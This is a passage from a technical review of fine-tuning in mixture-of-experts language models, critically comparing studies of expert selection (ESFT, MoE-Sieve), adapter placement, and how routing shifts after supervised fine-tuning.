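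The smaller differences may partly be noise. The paper gives no error bars for the task scores, and the 2.5-point drop on HumanEval when ESFT-Token used random experts amounts to about four of the 164 problems. Still, relevant experts outperform random ones in other models too. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026), for instance, reports a math score of 64.6% with selected experts and 60.8% with random ones.

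### Relevance is a measure of traffic

Both of ESFT's scores measure how much a task's tokens use an expert, but not what the expert does with them, so they don't show why relevant experts have an advantage. These experts may already have a function that suits the task, or they may simply get more training, since an expert learns only from the tokens that reach it.

The translation result fits the second explanation quite well. ESFT trained fewer experts for translation than for any other task, an average of 3.85 per layer with ESFT-Token. A random set of that size would handle about 6% of the selections, compared with at least 20% for the relevant set. The random experts therefore had less than a third as much data to learn from, and less influence on the output after training. For appliance commands, ESFT-Token trained 7.12 experts per layer, and a random set of that size would handle about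 11% of the selections.

Average traffic, at least, can't be the only factor. ESFT-Gate trained more experts for translation than ESFT-Token, yet its random version learned almost nothing, while the random version of ESFT-Token gained eight points. If a few experts handle most of the Cherokee text, a random draw could easily include some of them in one run and miss them in another. Repeating the draw several times for each setting would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

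A better control, which Wang and colleagues didn't run, would match the traffic instead of the number of experts. Researchers could pick less-used experts at random until the set also handles 20% of the selections, then train those. If the control experts did as well as the relevant ones, traffic would explain the whole advantage. If they did worse, the relevant experts probably had something useful before fine-tuning. The control set would have an advantage because it would contain more experts and so more trainable weights, which would make a worse result more convincing.

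### Does this show reuse?

In one respect, the experiment strongly supports reuse, because most experts didn't need to change for these tasks. When the team trained the relevant experts together with the shared experts, attention, router and embeddings, the average score was 50.8, compared with 51.0 for full fine-tuning. Training the remaining 13 billion parameters, all in experts that the task uses less, added only 0.2 points.

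Unless something prevents it, full fine-tuning will also change the experts that ESFT freezes, because they receive nearly four-fifths of a task's selections and get gradients from them. ESFT's success shows that a developer can adapt the model through a small set of existing experts, but it doesn't show how the model adapts when every weight is trained.

Researchers could test whether full fine-tuning depends on its changes to the less relevant experts by taking a fully fine-tuned model and resetting those experts to their old weights, which the ESFT study didn't do. If the score barely fell, the changes would have been mostly incidental. A large drop would mean that full fine-tuning had come to depend on them, even though ESFT can do without them. This would be the MoE counterpart of the experiment in which Prakash and colleagues moved the outputs of attention heads between models, and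 it would need only one fully tuned model for each task.

The result may also not be reuse when the task is new to the model. The untuned model scored only 14.5 on Cherokee translation, so the experts that received most of the Cherokee tokens weren't translating them well. After training, the model scored 36.2. The scores alone don't show whether the trained experts strengthened a weak ability they already had or learned a new one. If they learned a new one, the tokens would have kept their old route while the experts acquired a new function, which is new specialisation.

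Reuse is more plausible for math because the untuned model already solved more than half of the GSM8K problems. However, training random experts produced 63% to 64% of ESFT's gain on that benchmark. Training the better-suited experts helped more, but the model could also improve through others.

### Larger and smaller experts

The team argued that ESFT depends on fine-grained experts. If each expert handles several unrelated kinds of input, training it for one task will also affect the others. Testing this properly would take two models that differ only in the size of their experts. None were available, so the team simulated larger experts by tying together those in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

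They first counted how often each pair of experts appeared together in a token's top six, again using 131,072 tokens. Each expert's counts formed a row in a table, and the team treated two experts as similar if their rows were similar. They then searched for the most similar group of two or four experts, set it aside, and repeated the search until every expert belonged to a group. Each expert received its group's average router score, so the router selected all the experts in a group or none. One-eighth of the experts were still active for each token, so with groups of four, the router selected two of the 16 groups.

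On math, the only domain in this test, ESFT's performance fell faster than that of full fine-tuning as the groups got larger. ESFT also had to train more experts, which removed some of its efficiency advantage. This fits the team's argument, but the simulation puts ESFT at a disadvantage for another reason. The router had learned to select experts individually, so grouping them disrupts routing before fine-tuning begins. Full fine-tuning can retrain the router and attention to adjust to the new groups, whereas ESFT keeps them frozen. A model trained with large experts from the start wouldn't have this problem.

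Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they only simulated the coarse experts and tested a single model, so their results may not hold for Mixtral, with its eight large experts per layer, or for newer models with several hundred small ones. Later work suggests that finer selection helps a little. *From Experts to Sub-experts* (2026) describes a method that trains selected parts of experts, and reports an average of 44.93 on a medical benchmark, compared with 44.31 for ESFT.

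### Routing after training was not measured

ESFT freezes the router, but routes can still change in every MoE layer after the first, as they can whenever only experts are trained. Tokens could move towards the trained experts or away from them. Either way, some of the gain could come from rerouting, and the task scores are not enough to tell whether it does.

The paper's appendices don't settle whether training changed the routing. One compares the top experts in two samples of the same task to check the sample size, but it doesn't compare a model before and after training. Another shows example texts with tokens shaded darker the more trainable experts they use. Each token makes 156 selections, six in each of 26 layers, and with a threshold of 0.2, about 31 of them go to trainable experts on average. The darkest tokens tend to be typical of the task, such as digits in math problems, "plaintiff"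 and "defendant" in court cases, and "const" in code. This suggests that the selected experts respond to the content of the task, or at least to its vocabulary. But there are only a handful of examples, and they show which experts were open to training, not whether the routes moved.

Anyone could now make the missing comparison for ESFT, because DeepSeek's *ESFT vanilla lite* page provides the untuned model and links to the tuned ones. A researcher would run the same text through both versions, calculate the top-k overlap for each layer, and check whether the experts that ESFT selected are still the most relevant. Repeating this for full fine-tuning, which can also change the router and attention, would show whether a model still uses the same experts when training doesn't restrict what can change.

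## Training other parts: attention, adapters and whole expert blocks

ESFT trained only some of the experts and learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning. Two years earlier, Zoph, Bello and colleagues at Google (2022) had found in *ST-MoE* that training only the MoE layers did badly, while training everything else worked about as well as full fine-tuning. More recent studies mostly favour the MoE layers over attention, but they disagree about which experts to train. In some of them, the model learned the task without any change to its experts.

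### The ST-MoE experiment

This experiment used ST-MoE-L, which has 32 experts in each MoE layer and sends each token to at most two of them. Only every fourth feed-forward network is an MoE layer, but these layers hold about 80% of the model's parameters. The team trained different subsets of the weights and averaged each result over five runs. Training only the ordinary feed-forward networks worked slightly better than training everything, while training only the MoE layers was by far the worst option.

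Zoph and colleagues wanted to reduce overfitting, where a model fits its training examples but does poorly on new ones. They had seen this on CommitmentBank, a language-understanding task with 250 training examples, where the MoE model fitted the training set faster than a comparable dense model but scored lower on held-out examples. On ReCoRD, a task with over 100,000 examples, the MoE model did better on both.

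Training only the MoE layers also led to a much higher training loss, so overfitting doesn't explain why it failed. Zoph and colleagues suggest that the trained weights had too little influence on the output, since only a quarter of the feed-forward layers were MoE layers and each token used at most two experts per layer.

The amount and variety of data also affected how well fine-tuning worked on early MoE models. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) found that MoE models generally did worse than dense ones when fine-tuned directly on a single task. After instruction tuning on 1,836 tasks, with every weight trainable, the MoE models did better. For example, among models that use about 0.3 billion operations per token, the best MoE model averaged 40.4 across four groups of benchmarks, compared with 33.9 for the dense model.

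Computation per token may also affect how well a model fine-tunes. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts that used only as much computation as a dense model with 2 billion parameters. The model that fine-tuned best had 128 experts and used as much computation as a dense model with 11 billion parameters.

### Attention or the MoE layers

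Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning attention with fine-tuning the MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained each model on math and on the appliance-command data from the DeepSeek experiment, using up to 80,000 examples per task and three runs per setting. The table gives the average task score and the change on two general benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) and IFEval (instruction following). All settings had a similar number of trainable parameters except the last, which had about twice as many.

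| What the team trained | Task score | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 61.7% | −10.4 | −7.9 |
| Adapter beside the experts | 68.6% | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| Adapter beside the experts, and router | 68.1% | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Attention and adapter | 67.0% | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Attention and adapter, double size | 64.8% | −2.2 | −2.4 |

Training attention alone gave the lowest task score and caused the most forgetting. Adding the same attention updates to the full-size adapter lowered its score from 68.6% to 64.8%, so a shortage of trainable parameters can't fully explain the result. The learning rate could still explain part of the difference, since the team tried at most three values, each ten times the last.

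Li and colleagues call the second setting "expert-only", but it doesn't train any of the original experts. It adds one small low-rank network beside the whole expert block in each layer. Every token passes through this adapter, whichever experts the router selects, so it works much like a small shared expert. Its high score shows that the MoE layer is a good place to add new computation, but we can learn little from it about the existing experts.

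In a second comparison, the team trained the router in every setting and also tested changes to the experts. Rank-1 updates to the weights of all the routed experts gave a task score of 68.5%, and a single adapter beside the block gave 68.4%, so the models could learn these tasks about equally well with or without changes to the routed experts. Updating the experts preserved general abilities better. MMLU-Pro scores rose by 0.8 points and IFEval scores fell by 1.4, while with the adapter they fell by 0.5 and 3.7.

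Li and colleagues argue that small updates to an expert's weights reuse what the expert already computes. Each expert has three weight matrices, $G$, $U$ and $D$, and its output is

$$f(x) = D\,[\sigma(Gx) \odot Ux]$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If training adds a rank-one matrix $ab^\top$ to $U$, the output changes by exactly

$$\Delta f(x) = (b^\top x)\, D\, \mathrm{Diag}(a)\, \sigma(Gx)$$

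where $\mathrm{Diag}(a)$ is a diagonal matrix with the entries of $a$. The new vectors $a$ and $b$ only rescale the features $\sigma(Gx)$, which the expert computed before training, and the result still passes through the old matrix $D$.

The team then measured whether the changes in each expert's output were concentrated in the directions where $D$ is strongest. A score of one means the changes follow $D$'s profile, and zero means they are spread evenly. In Qwen3, rank-1 updates to the experts scored 0.81 after training on math and 0.73 after training on appliance commands. Separate adapters placed beside each expert scored only 0.14 and 0.09.

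This is evidence of reuse inside the experts, but much of the result follows from the arithmetic, since any change to $G$ or $U$ has to pass through $D$. The scores also come from random synthetic inputs, so they don't show whether an expert keeps its old function on real text.

### LoRA on the busiest experts

*MoE-Sieve* (Manzoni, 2026) combines ESFT's expert selection with LoRA. In each layer, it ranks experts by how many of the task's tokens they receive, much as ESFT-Token does, and applies LoRA to the top quarter. It also trains attention, the router and any shared experts, all of which ESFT leaves frozen.

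Across ten datasets, the busiest quarter of experts accounted for an average of 53% of selections in OLMoE, 43% in DeepSeekMoE-16B and 37% in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. Which experts were busiest depended on the task. Manzoni compared the sets of busiest experts using the Jaccard index, the number of experts two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. In OLMoE, two programming datasets scored 0.83, while one of those datasets and a set of Wikipedia text scored 0.13, about what two random sets of experts would score.

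Manzoni also reports that routing is four to five times more even across the whole model than within a layer, and attributes this to the load-balancing loss. But averaging alone would produce the same ratios. The whole-model figure adds up the traffic of experts that have the same number in different layers. Expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next, so their independent imbalances partly cancel in the sum. This would make the measured imbalance about 4 times smaller in OLMoE, which has 16 layers, and 4.9 times smaller in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 24.

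Training the busiest quarter gave almost the same accuracy as training every expert, averaged over eight runs per setting:

| Model | Task | LoRA on all experts | LoRA on the busiest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Spider (database queries) | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| OLMoE | GSM8K (math) | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| OLMoE | HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Spider | 52.0% | 51.1% |
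| Qwen1.5-MoE | GSM8K | 59.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | HellaSwag | 88.5% | 89.3% |

Results also varied less between runs in five of the six cases. Manzoni hypothesizes that rarely used experts get few and inconsistent gradients, so training them mostly adds noise.

The comparison with randomly chosen experts covers only OLMoE on GSM8K. Training the busiest 16 of the 64 experts in each layer gave a score of 30.4%, compared with 27.9% for 16 random ones. With eight experts per layer, the scores were 29.1% and 27.0%. Training the eight busiest experts therefore worked better than training 16 random ones, which Manzoni takes as confirmation that the selection captures real specialisation.

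Traffic could explain this result just as well. On GSM8K, the 16 busiest experts handle about 57% of selections, while 16 random ones would handle 25% on average. The busiest eight must handle at least half of the 57%, or about 28%, so even they would normally get more training data than the random 16. As with ESFT, the experiment had no control matched for traffic.

Selecting experts worked less well for Li and colleagues. They tested DAS-LoRA, which picks experts by comparing how the router uses them on task data and on reference data. It scored 64.8%, while rank-2 updates to all the experts, with a similar number of trainable parameters, scored 69.1%. But DAS-LoRA trained only eight of the 128 experts per layer in Qwen3 and Gemma and four of 32 in GPT-OSS, with attention frozen. Manzoni trained a quarter of the experts and also attention, which could learn what the frozen experts did not.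 DAS-LoRA was not compared with training randomly chosen experts, so it is unclear whether it picked unsuitable experts or just too few.

### Adapters with a router of their own

A developer can also freeze all the original weights and add several small adapters beside the experts, with a new router to choose among them. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Routed Fine-Tuning*, tested this in OLMoE and Mixtral on 14 commonsense and arithmetic benchmarks. They compared it with LoRA applied to two of the attention matrices, using a similar number of active trainable parameters.

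Adapters beside the experts usually did better than LoRA on attention. In one OLMoE comparison, two adapters with their own router averaged 56.5%, and LoRA on attention averaged 50.5%. In Mixtral, the scores were 85.4% and 82.8%. Over all nine comparisons, the average gain was 5.8 points when larger benchmarks counted for more and 3.9 points when all benchmarks counted equally.

Training attention worked nearly as well as training routed adapters when attention had more trainable parameters. On the common-sense tasks, OLMoE scored 68.0% with rank-64 LoRA on attention and 68.8% with two routed adapters. The adapters used about a quarter as many active trainable parameters.

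Liu and colleagues' models may also have been able to learn much more than they did. No OLMoE result in their main comparison is above 10% on GSM8K, whereas Manzoni reached 30% by training directly on GSM8K with a learning rate 40 times higher. Liu and colleagues used one learning rate for every method in OLMoE, so their comparison may partly reflect which method learns fastest at a low learning rate.

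One of their designs, which bears more directly on reuse, pairs each of OLMoE's 64 experts with an adapter and lets the pretrained router control both. At every adapter size, this design outperformed 64 adapters with a new router, which suggests that the way OLMoE already divides tokens among its experts is useful for learning new tasks. A new router may also be hard to train with so many adapters, since many designs with a new router and fewer adapters did better than the paired design.

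Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ranked similar adapter designs very differently. Li and colleagues found that placing an adapter beside each expert scored only 64.7%, well below a single adapter shared by all tokens. Liu and colleagues found that pairing adapters with experts was among the best designs, while a single shared adapter got worse as it grew. The two studies used different models, tasks and adapter sizes, and only Li and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate for each design. There is not yet good evidence that adapters need routing.

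### No common default

Researchers disagree about where LoRA is normally applied in an MoE model. Manzoni describes LoRA on every expert as standard, while Liu and colleagues call LoRA on two attention matrices the most popular choice when the parameter budget is tight. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "fine-tuned with LoRA" alone whether the experts' weights changed.

Studies also differ on whether to train the router and whether to use the load-balancing loss. Manzoni trained the router, while Liu and colleagues froze the original router. Li and colleagues turned the loss off in most of their comparisons, but Liu and colleagues kept it on, as did Zhou and colleagues.

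Zoph and colleagues found that the load-balancing loss slightly improved fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues found that it lowered task scores. Zoph and colleagues' model, ST-MoE, limits how many tokens each expert can process, which may explain the difference. Tokens over the limit skip the expert. At the two tightest limits, the model scored 86.5 and 86.7 with the loss and 85.7 and 85.8 without it, and fewer tokens skipped an expert when the loss was used. At the two loosest limits, where hardly any tokens skipped an expert, the loss made almost no difference to the scores. A model without such a limit would not get this benefit.

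### Why the results disagree

The best explanation for ST-MoE's poor result is that few of its layers contain experts, whereas ESFT could train experts in almost every layer. This also fits the high training loss that Zoph and colleagues observed. Researchers could test it by training the experts in only every fourth layer of OLMoE and checking whether the model still learns the task.

The effect of expert size is harder to judge. ST-MoE sends each token to two of 32 experts and Qwen3 sends each to eight of 128, so an average expert gets one-sixteenth of the tokens in both models. Li and colleagues still got good results by updating expert weights in a group of models that included Qwen3. The share of tokens per expert is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, although eight small experts may offer more useful combinations than two large ones.

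A shortage of data doesn't explain the result well either. Small datasets make overfitting more likely, but they are usually easier to fit, and ST-MoE's experts failed to fit the training data. Data may matter more for the comparison between MoE and dense models, where Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking reversed after training on many tasks.

### Where a task can be learned

Training some parts of a model while freezing the rest shows which parts are sufficient for learning a task. In the DeepSeek experiment, training only randomly chosen experts or only the shared experts was enough for large gains on appliance commands. Li and colleagues found that adapters trained beside frozen experts also work well on average across this task and math. Since several parts are sufficient, none of these routed experts can be strictly necessary.

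Full fine-tuning may still change parts of the model that could stay frozen with little effect on final quality. In ST-MoE, training everything outside the MoE layers gave about the same final quality as training all the weights. But training all the weights reached a lower training loss, so the changes in the MoE layers did help the model fit its training examples. To find out where these changes occur, researchers have to compare a model before and after full fine-tuning.

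## Routing before and after supervised fine-tuning

Researchers can measure rerouting by running the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and recording which experts the router selects for each token. In one comparison, ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) replaced more than half of the experts used for a token, but the amount of rerouting poorly predicted how well the model had learned. Some routing results also depend heavily on how researchers measure them.

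### Measuring a change of route

The simplest measure is expert utilisation, the share of tokens that select a given expert. Dividing it by $k$, the number of experts each token selects, gives the selection ratio used in expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT), which sums to one across a layer. Write $p$ for these ratios before fine-tuning and $q$ for those after. The total variation distance between them,

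$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

is the fraction of selections that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Another common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares $p$ and $q$ with their average. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate, up to a fixed limit.

Utilisation adds up the choices of many tokens, so it can stay the same even when individual tokens go to different experts. Top-k overlap measures the share of each token's experts that stays the same after fine-tuning. Researchers average it over tokens and layers.

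Lee and colleagues add a third kind of measure, based on which experts are selected together. For each layer, they count how often each pair of experts is selected for the same token and keep the most frequent 10% of pairs. A standard algorithm then divides the experts into communities that tend to be selected together. To compare the communities before and after fine-tuning, they use normalised mutual information (NMI), which is one when the two divisions are identical and zero when they are unrelated.

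These measures can give very different results. Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two per token. Before fine-tuning, the router sends nouns to experts 1 and 2 and an equal number of verbs to experts 3 and 4. After fine-tuning, the nouns and verbs have swapped experts. The utilisation and communities are unchanged, but the top-k overlap is zero. However, any shift in utilisation lowers the overlap, because at least the same fraction of individual selections must change. The overlap therefore can't be higher than one minus the TVD.

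### How far the routes moved in Moonlight

Lee and colleagues ran their main experiments on Moonlight-16B-A3B, an open model from Moonshot AI. Like DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it has 64 routed experts and two shared experts per layer, and each token uses six of the routed experts. The team fine-tuned one copy of the base model on 20,000 math examples and another on 20,000 coding examples, each for five passes, or 782 steps. They then compared routing on about 5,000 tokens of held-out text from the same domain.

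After plain SFT, with no load-balancing loss, the top-k overlap with the base model was 0.469 for math and 0.482 for code, so a token kept on average fewer than three of its six experts in each layer. The TVD was about 0.32 for both. On math text, 53% of selections changed. If the TVD was calculated from selection counts, about 32 of those 53 percentage points were a net shift towards different experts, and the other 21 were swaps between tokens that cancelled out.

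The overlap of 0.469 is about five times the 0.094 expected from two random sets of six experts out of 64, but that baseline assumes that tokens use all 64 experts evenly. Text from one domain used the equivalent of only 13 to 18 experts in Moonlight, by a measure based on entropy. If both versions of the model used the same 16 experts evenly and assigned tokens at random, the overlap would be 0.375. Fine-tuning also shifted which experts were popular, so the true baseline is probably somewhat below 0.375. Researchers could measure it by comparing each token's old route with a different token's new one.

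A second useful check would compare two runs of the same fine-tuning. If the tuned models' expert choices matched each other much more closely than they matched the base model's, training would be changing the routing in a consistent way. If not, many of the changes could be close to arbitrary, with small shifts in the scores replacing one expert in the top six with another that scored almost the same. Lee and colleagues trained three models per setting but compared each only with the base model.

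### Does holding on to old routes help?

The team's own method, router prior bias, pulls the router towards its old choices during training. They first run each training example through the base model and average the router's probabilities, separately for the question and the answer. This gives a prior $\pi_i$ for each expert. During training, they add a bias to the router's scores before it selects experts:

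$$z'_i = z_i + \beta\left(\log \pi_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi_j\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the current score, $N$ is the number of experts and $\beta$ sets the strength, usually one. The team also limits very high and very low priors. With four experts and priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the biases would be 0.59, 0.30, −0.10 and −0.79. The router can still send a token to an expert with a negative bias if the token's score for that expert is high enough. The team removes the bias after training, so evaluation uses the model's ordinary router.

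They also tested a simpler method, penalizing the squared distance between the router's weights and their original values. They used a coefficient of 0.001 for the load-balancing condition. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks in the training domain and six outside it, along with the top-k overlap. The base scores are averages of the individual results that Lee and colleagues published.

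| Method | Math training: math score | Math training: other tasks | Math training: overlap | Code training: code score | Code training: other tasks | Code training: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tuning | 26.85 | 12.56 | – | 12.21 | 19.89 | – |
| Plain SFT | 29.44 | 15.65 | 0.469 | 28.34 | 35.83 | 0.482 |
| Load-balancing loss | 31.91 | 14.97 | 0.420 | 30.73 | 35.56 | 0.391 |
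| Router prior bias | 45.77 | 19.53 | 0.485 | 41.37 | 38.70 | 0.481 |
| Penalty on router weights | 44.38 | 19.34 | 0.480 | 41.50 | 38.28 | 0.486 |

The soft pull raised the math score by 16 points over plain SFT, while the overlap rose by only 0.016, or about a tenth of an expert per token. For code, the score rose by 13 points and the overlap didn't rise. The load-balancing loss rerouted more tokens than plain SFT, yet gave slightly higher scores in the training domain. Keeping more of the old routes therefore can't explain the gains, at least as measured by overlap.

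The two soft pulls do differ from the other methods in community NMI, which on math was 0.63 with either soft pull, 0.58 with plain SFT and 0.55 with the load-balancing loss. Lee and colleagues think this is a by-product of the soft pull, not the cause of the higher scores, because forcing the old routes during training preserved the communities at least as well but gave lower scores. They also built random graphs that kept each expert's popularity but removed any tendency for experts to appear in particular pairs. The real graphs' NMI was only 0.04 to 0.09 higher, so most of the apparent preservation of communities could come from the same experts staying popular.

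With the penalty on router weights, the router's matrix stayed close to the original, yet more than half of each token's experts still changed. Most of this change probably came from the vectors that reach the router, which depend on the attention layers and the experts below. Moonlight also has a separate bias for each expert that developers can adjust to balance the load. The team switched off these adjustments when using router prior bias, but the paper doesn't specify whether plain SFT kept them, so the adjustments could account for some of the difference between the two methods.

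### Why the Moonlight gain is hard to interpret

The scores look odd. The base model's score on the GSM8K math benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points across five evaluation runs, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in a usable form. Plain SFT on math lowered the score on MATH-500, a harder math benchmark, from 26.2 to 19.5, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 26.4 to 13.7. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give about 25, so the tuned model must often have failed to produce a readable choice.

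Plain SFT on *code* gave an average math score of 45.87, slightly above the 45.77 from training on math with router prior bias. Moonlight could evidently solve many of these problems without any math fine-tuning. The low score after plain SFT on math therefore seems to reflect some harm from that training, perhaps to how the model formats or finishes its answers. Router prior bias appears to have prevented most of this harm rather than helped the model learn more math.

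Results from a second math dataset support this interpretation. When Lee and colleagues trained Moonlight on about 94,000 examples from OpenR1-Math-220k, plain SFT averaged 40.44 across all nine benchmarks, compared with 20.25 after training on the original math data. Router prior bias averaged 41.40, only about one point more than plain SFT, while the load-balancing loss averaged far less, at 31.20.

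On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, router prior bias lost its advantage over plain SFT. After training on the original math data, plain SFT averaged 56.96 and router prior bias 57.58, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. After training on code, plain SFT led 64.10 to 63.13. The load-balancing loss came last in both cases, though its gap on code was too small to distinguish from noise. Lee and colleagues say they don't know which property of a model determines whether router prior bias helps. They report overlap only for Moonlight, so it is unknown whether SFT changed Qwen3's routing as much.

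### Does fine-tuning reuse groups of experts?

Lee and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning reuses specialisation at the level of groups of experts rather than individual experts. Their evidence comes from two changes to the prior. In the "hard" conditions, the prior alone determines which experts run during training, so every token in a question or answer goes to the same six. In the "shuffled" conditions, they permute the experts in the prior, either within each community or across the whole layer. The table gives Moonlight's average score over all nine benchmarks. Plain SFT averaged 20.25 with math training and 33.34 with code training.

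| Routing during training | Share of the prior's top six changed (math / code) | Math training | Code training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pull, original prior | – | 28.27 | 39.59 |
| Soft pull, shuffled within communities | 46% / 60% | 27.23 | 38.96 |
| Hard, original prior (one run) | – | 24.08 | 31.54 |
| Hard, shuffled within communities | 46% / 60% | 18.77 | 24.87 |
| Hard, shuffled across the layer | 90% / 91% | 3.59 | 17.96 |

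Under hard routing, shuffling across the layer lowered scores by 15.2 more points on math and 6.9 more on code than shuffling within communities. This is the team's main evidence that groups of experts are reused. But shuffling across the layer also changed far more of the prior. With code training, the within-community shuffle changed 60% of the top six experts and lowered the score by 6.7 points, while the layer-wide shuffle changed 91% and lowered it by 13.6. If the loss grew in proportion to the change, the layer-wide shuffle would have lowered the score by about 10 points, so the larger change could account for about half of the extra loss. On math, it could account for about a third. A fairer control would shuffle across communities but change only as many experts as the within-community shuffle did.

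Hard routing also creates a mismatch between training and evaluation, because the override applies only in training and the ordinary router chooses the experts at evaluation. Many tokens then go to experts that were hardly trained, while the attention layers and shared experts have adapted to the output of other experts. The more the shuffle changes the prior, the worse this mismatch becomes. Scores would therefore fall most under the layer-wide shuffle even if the communities had no significance.

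One test would be to keep the override on at evaluation. The model wouldn't have written the answer yet, so the team would have to estimate the answer's prior, but the domain average might be good enough. An easier test, which Lee and colleagues didn't report, would be a *soft* pull towards a prior shuffled across the whole layer. Soft pulls cause much less mismatch. If this one worked nearly as well as the soft pull towards a prior shuffled within communities, the communities would not matter much.

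Results from DeepSeek-V2-Lite don't support the claim either. Hard routing again did much worse than a soft pull, but shuffling across the layer scored slightly higher than shuffling within communities, at 7.80 versus 5.58 on math and 9.05 versus 8.30 on code. These results come from single runs. The experiments give good reason not to force routes during training and then release them, but they don't establish that fine-tuning reuses groups of experts.

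### Concentrated or diffuse routing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite

Lee and colleagues attribute the weak communities in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to routing that is diffuse and nearly the same for math and code. This seems to contradict the 2024 probe behind ESFT, in which routing for each task concentrated on a few experts and different tasks shared almost none of their top six. Both teams studied the same model, although the ESFT team first trained it as an assistant.

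The new figures come from a routing distribution averaged over all layers. Its distance from perfectly even routing, measured as the sum of absolute differences, was 0.14 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.54 in Moonlight, on a scale from zero to almost two. The distance between math and code was 0.07 and 0.37, respectively. Averaging over layers hides concentration within them, as it did in Manzoni's whole-model figures, whereas ESFT's probe measured each layer separately.

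If imbalances in the model's 26 MoE layers are independent, averaging over the layers shrinks them by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.1. A distance of 0.14 after averaging would then correspond to about 0.71 within a typical layer. If the experts' popularity follows an exponential distribution, which has about that distance from uniform, the four busiest of 64 experts handle at least 20% of the selections. The released ESFT models needed between 3.85 and 7.12 experts per layer to cover the same share, so averaging could explain the difference in concentration.

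The independence assumption is questionable, though, because the same correction would give Moonlight an impossible distance of 2.8 within each layer. Some of Moonlight's imbalances must be correlated across layers, and the same could be true of DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Averaging is a less convincing explanation for the similarity between math and code. It would shrink the distance between the two domains and each domain's distance from even routing by the same factor. If the domains favoured unrelated experts, the first distance should therefore still be about 1.4 times the second, or 0.20, which is nearly three times the observed 0.07. The choice of text may contribute to the similarity. Lee and colleagues took both domains from a single collection of answers written by one language model, GLM-5.1, so the math and code examples probably share a lot of phrasing and formatting. ESFT's tasks came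 from more varied sources.

The disagreement may also come from the difference between probabilities and selections. Suppose a router selects one of four experts per token and gives them probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 for every token. The average probabilities are almost even, but the router always selects the first expert. ESFT's scores counted only selected experts. The paper on router prior bias doesn't specify whether it used probabilities or selections to measure distance from even routing, although the prior itself averages probabilities over all 64 experts.

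Moonlight shows how much such choices matter. Its distance of 0.54 from uniform in the first probe means that its routing was spread over the equivalent of at least 27 experts, but when Lee and colleagues counted selections in another probe, they found the equivalent of 13 to 18. Averaging over layers, the use of probabilities or the choice of text must have made the routing look much more even in the first probe.

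In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently measured routing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite's chat version. They used probabilities, as in the prior measurements, but examined each middle layer separately. In each, they identified up to eight "task experts", whose average probability rose most when the model correctly answered task questions, compared with general text. They then compared these sets using the Jaccard index, as Manzoni did. The overlap between GSM8K and MMLU was 0.054, slightly below the 0.071 expected by chance. For GSM8K questions in English, Chinese and Spanish, it was 0.458.

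The GSM8K experts that the three languages shared nevertheless received only about 18% of the total probability, compared with the 12.5% that eight experts would receive under perfectly even routing. The router can therefore favour different experts for different tasks while spreading its probability widely. This explains much of the disagreement, because ESFT's top-six comparison depends on how the experts rank, not on how far ahead the top ones are. To settle the rest, researchers could count the expert selections in each layer on both teams' texts and see how many experts account for 20% of them.

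### Rerouting with a frozen router

Many developers freeze the router during fine-tuning, but this doesn't keep tokens on their old routes. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, froze the routers of Mixtral and OLMoE and applied LoRA to the attention layers, the experts or both. They trained Mixtral on code and OLMoE on clinical guidelines, each for one pass through the data. They were interested in security because an attacker who can see a model's routing may be able to infer what kind of data its developer used.

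Expert utilisation changed in all three settings, with training only attention changing it most and training only the experts changing it least. In Mixtral, rank-8 additions have about 3.5 million parameters per layer for the experts and about 213,000 for attention, so the number of trainable parameters can't explain the result. One explanation is the order of the layers, since a changed expert can affect only the routers in later layers. Attention also lets tokens draw on one another, so a small change there can spread across the whole text.

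The location of the changes also depended on which parts were trained. When these included attention, utilisation changed most in the first four and last eight of Mixtral's 32 layers, and in the first three and last five of OLMoE's 16. Training only the experts spread the changes more evenly across layers, though they were slightly larger in later ones. Utilisation also differed more between the base model and each tuned model than between the tuned models. This suggests that training on the same data shifts routing in a partly consistent direction, whichever weights the developer trains.

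Without task scores for the three settings, the smaller change from expert training could mean either that the experts learned the task without much rerouting or that they learned less. The second explanation is less likely because Li and colleagues found that attention-only training gave the lowest task scores and the most forgetting, although they used different models. Utilisation also stays the same when tokens swap experts, so many more routes may have changed than these results suggest.

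The result fits the penalty experiment in Moonlight. Even when the router's weights are fixed or nearly fixed, changes in the rest of the network can send tokens to different experts. To preserve routes, a developer has to constrain which experts process each token.

### Larger changes inside the experts

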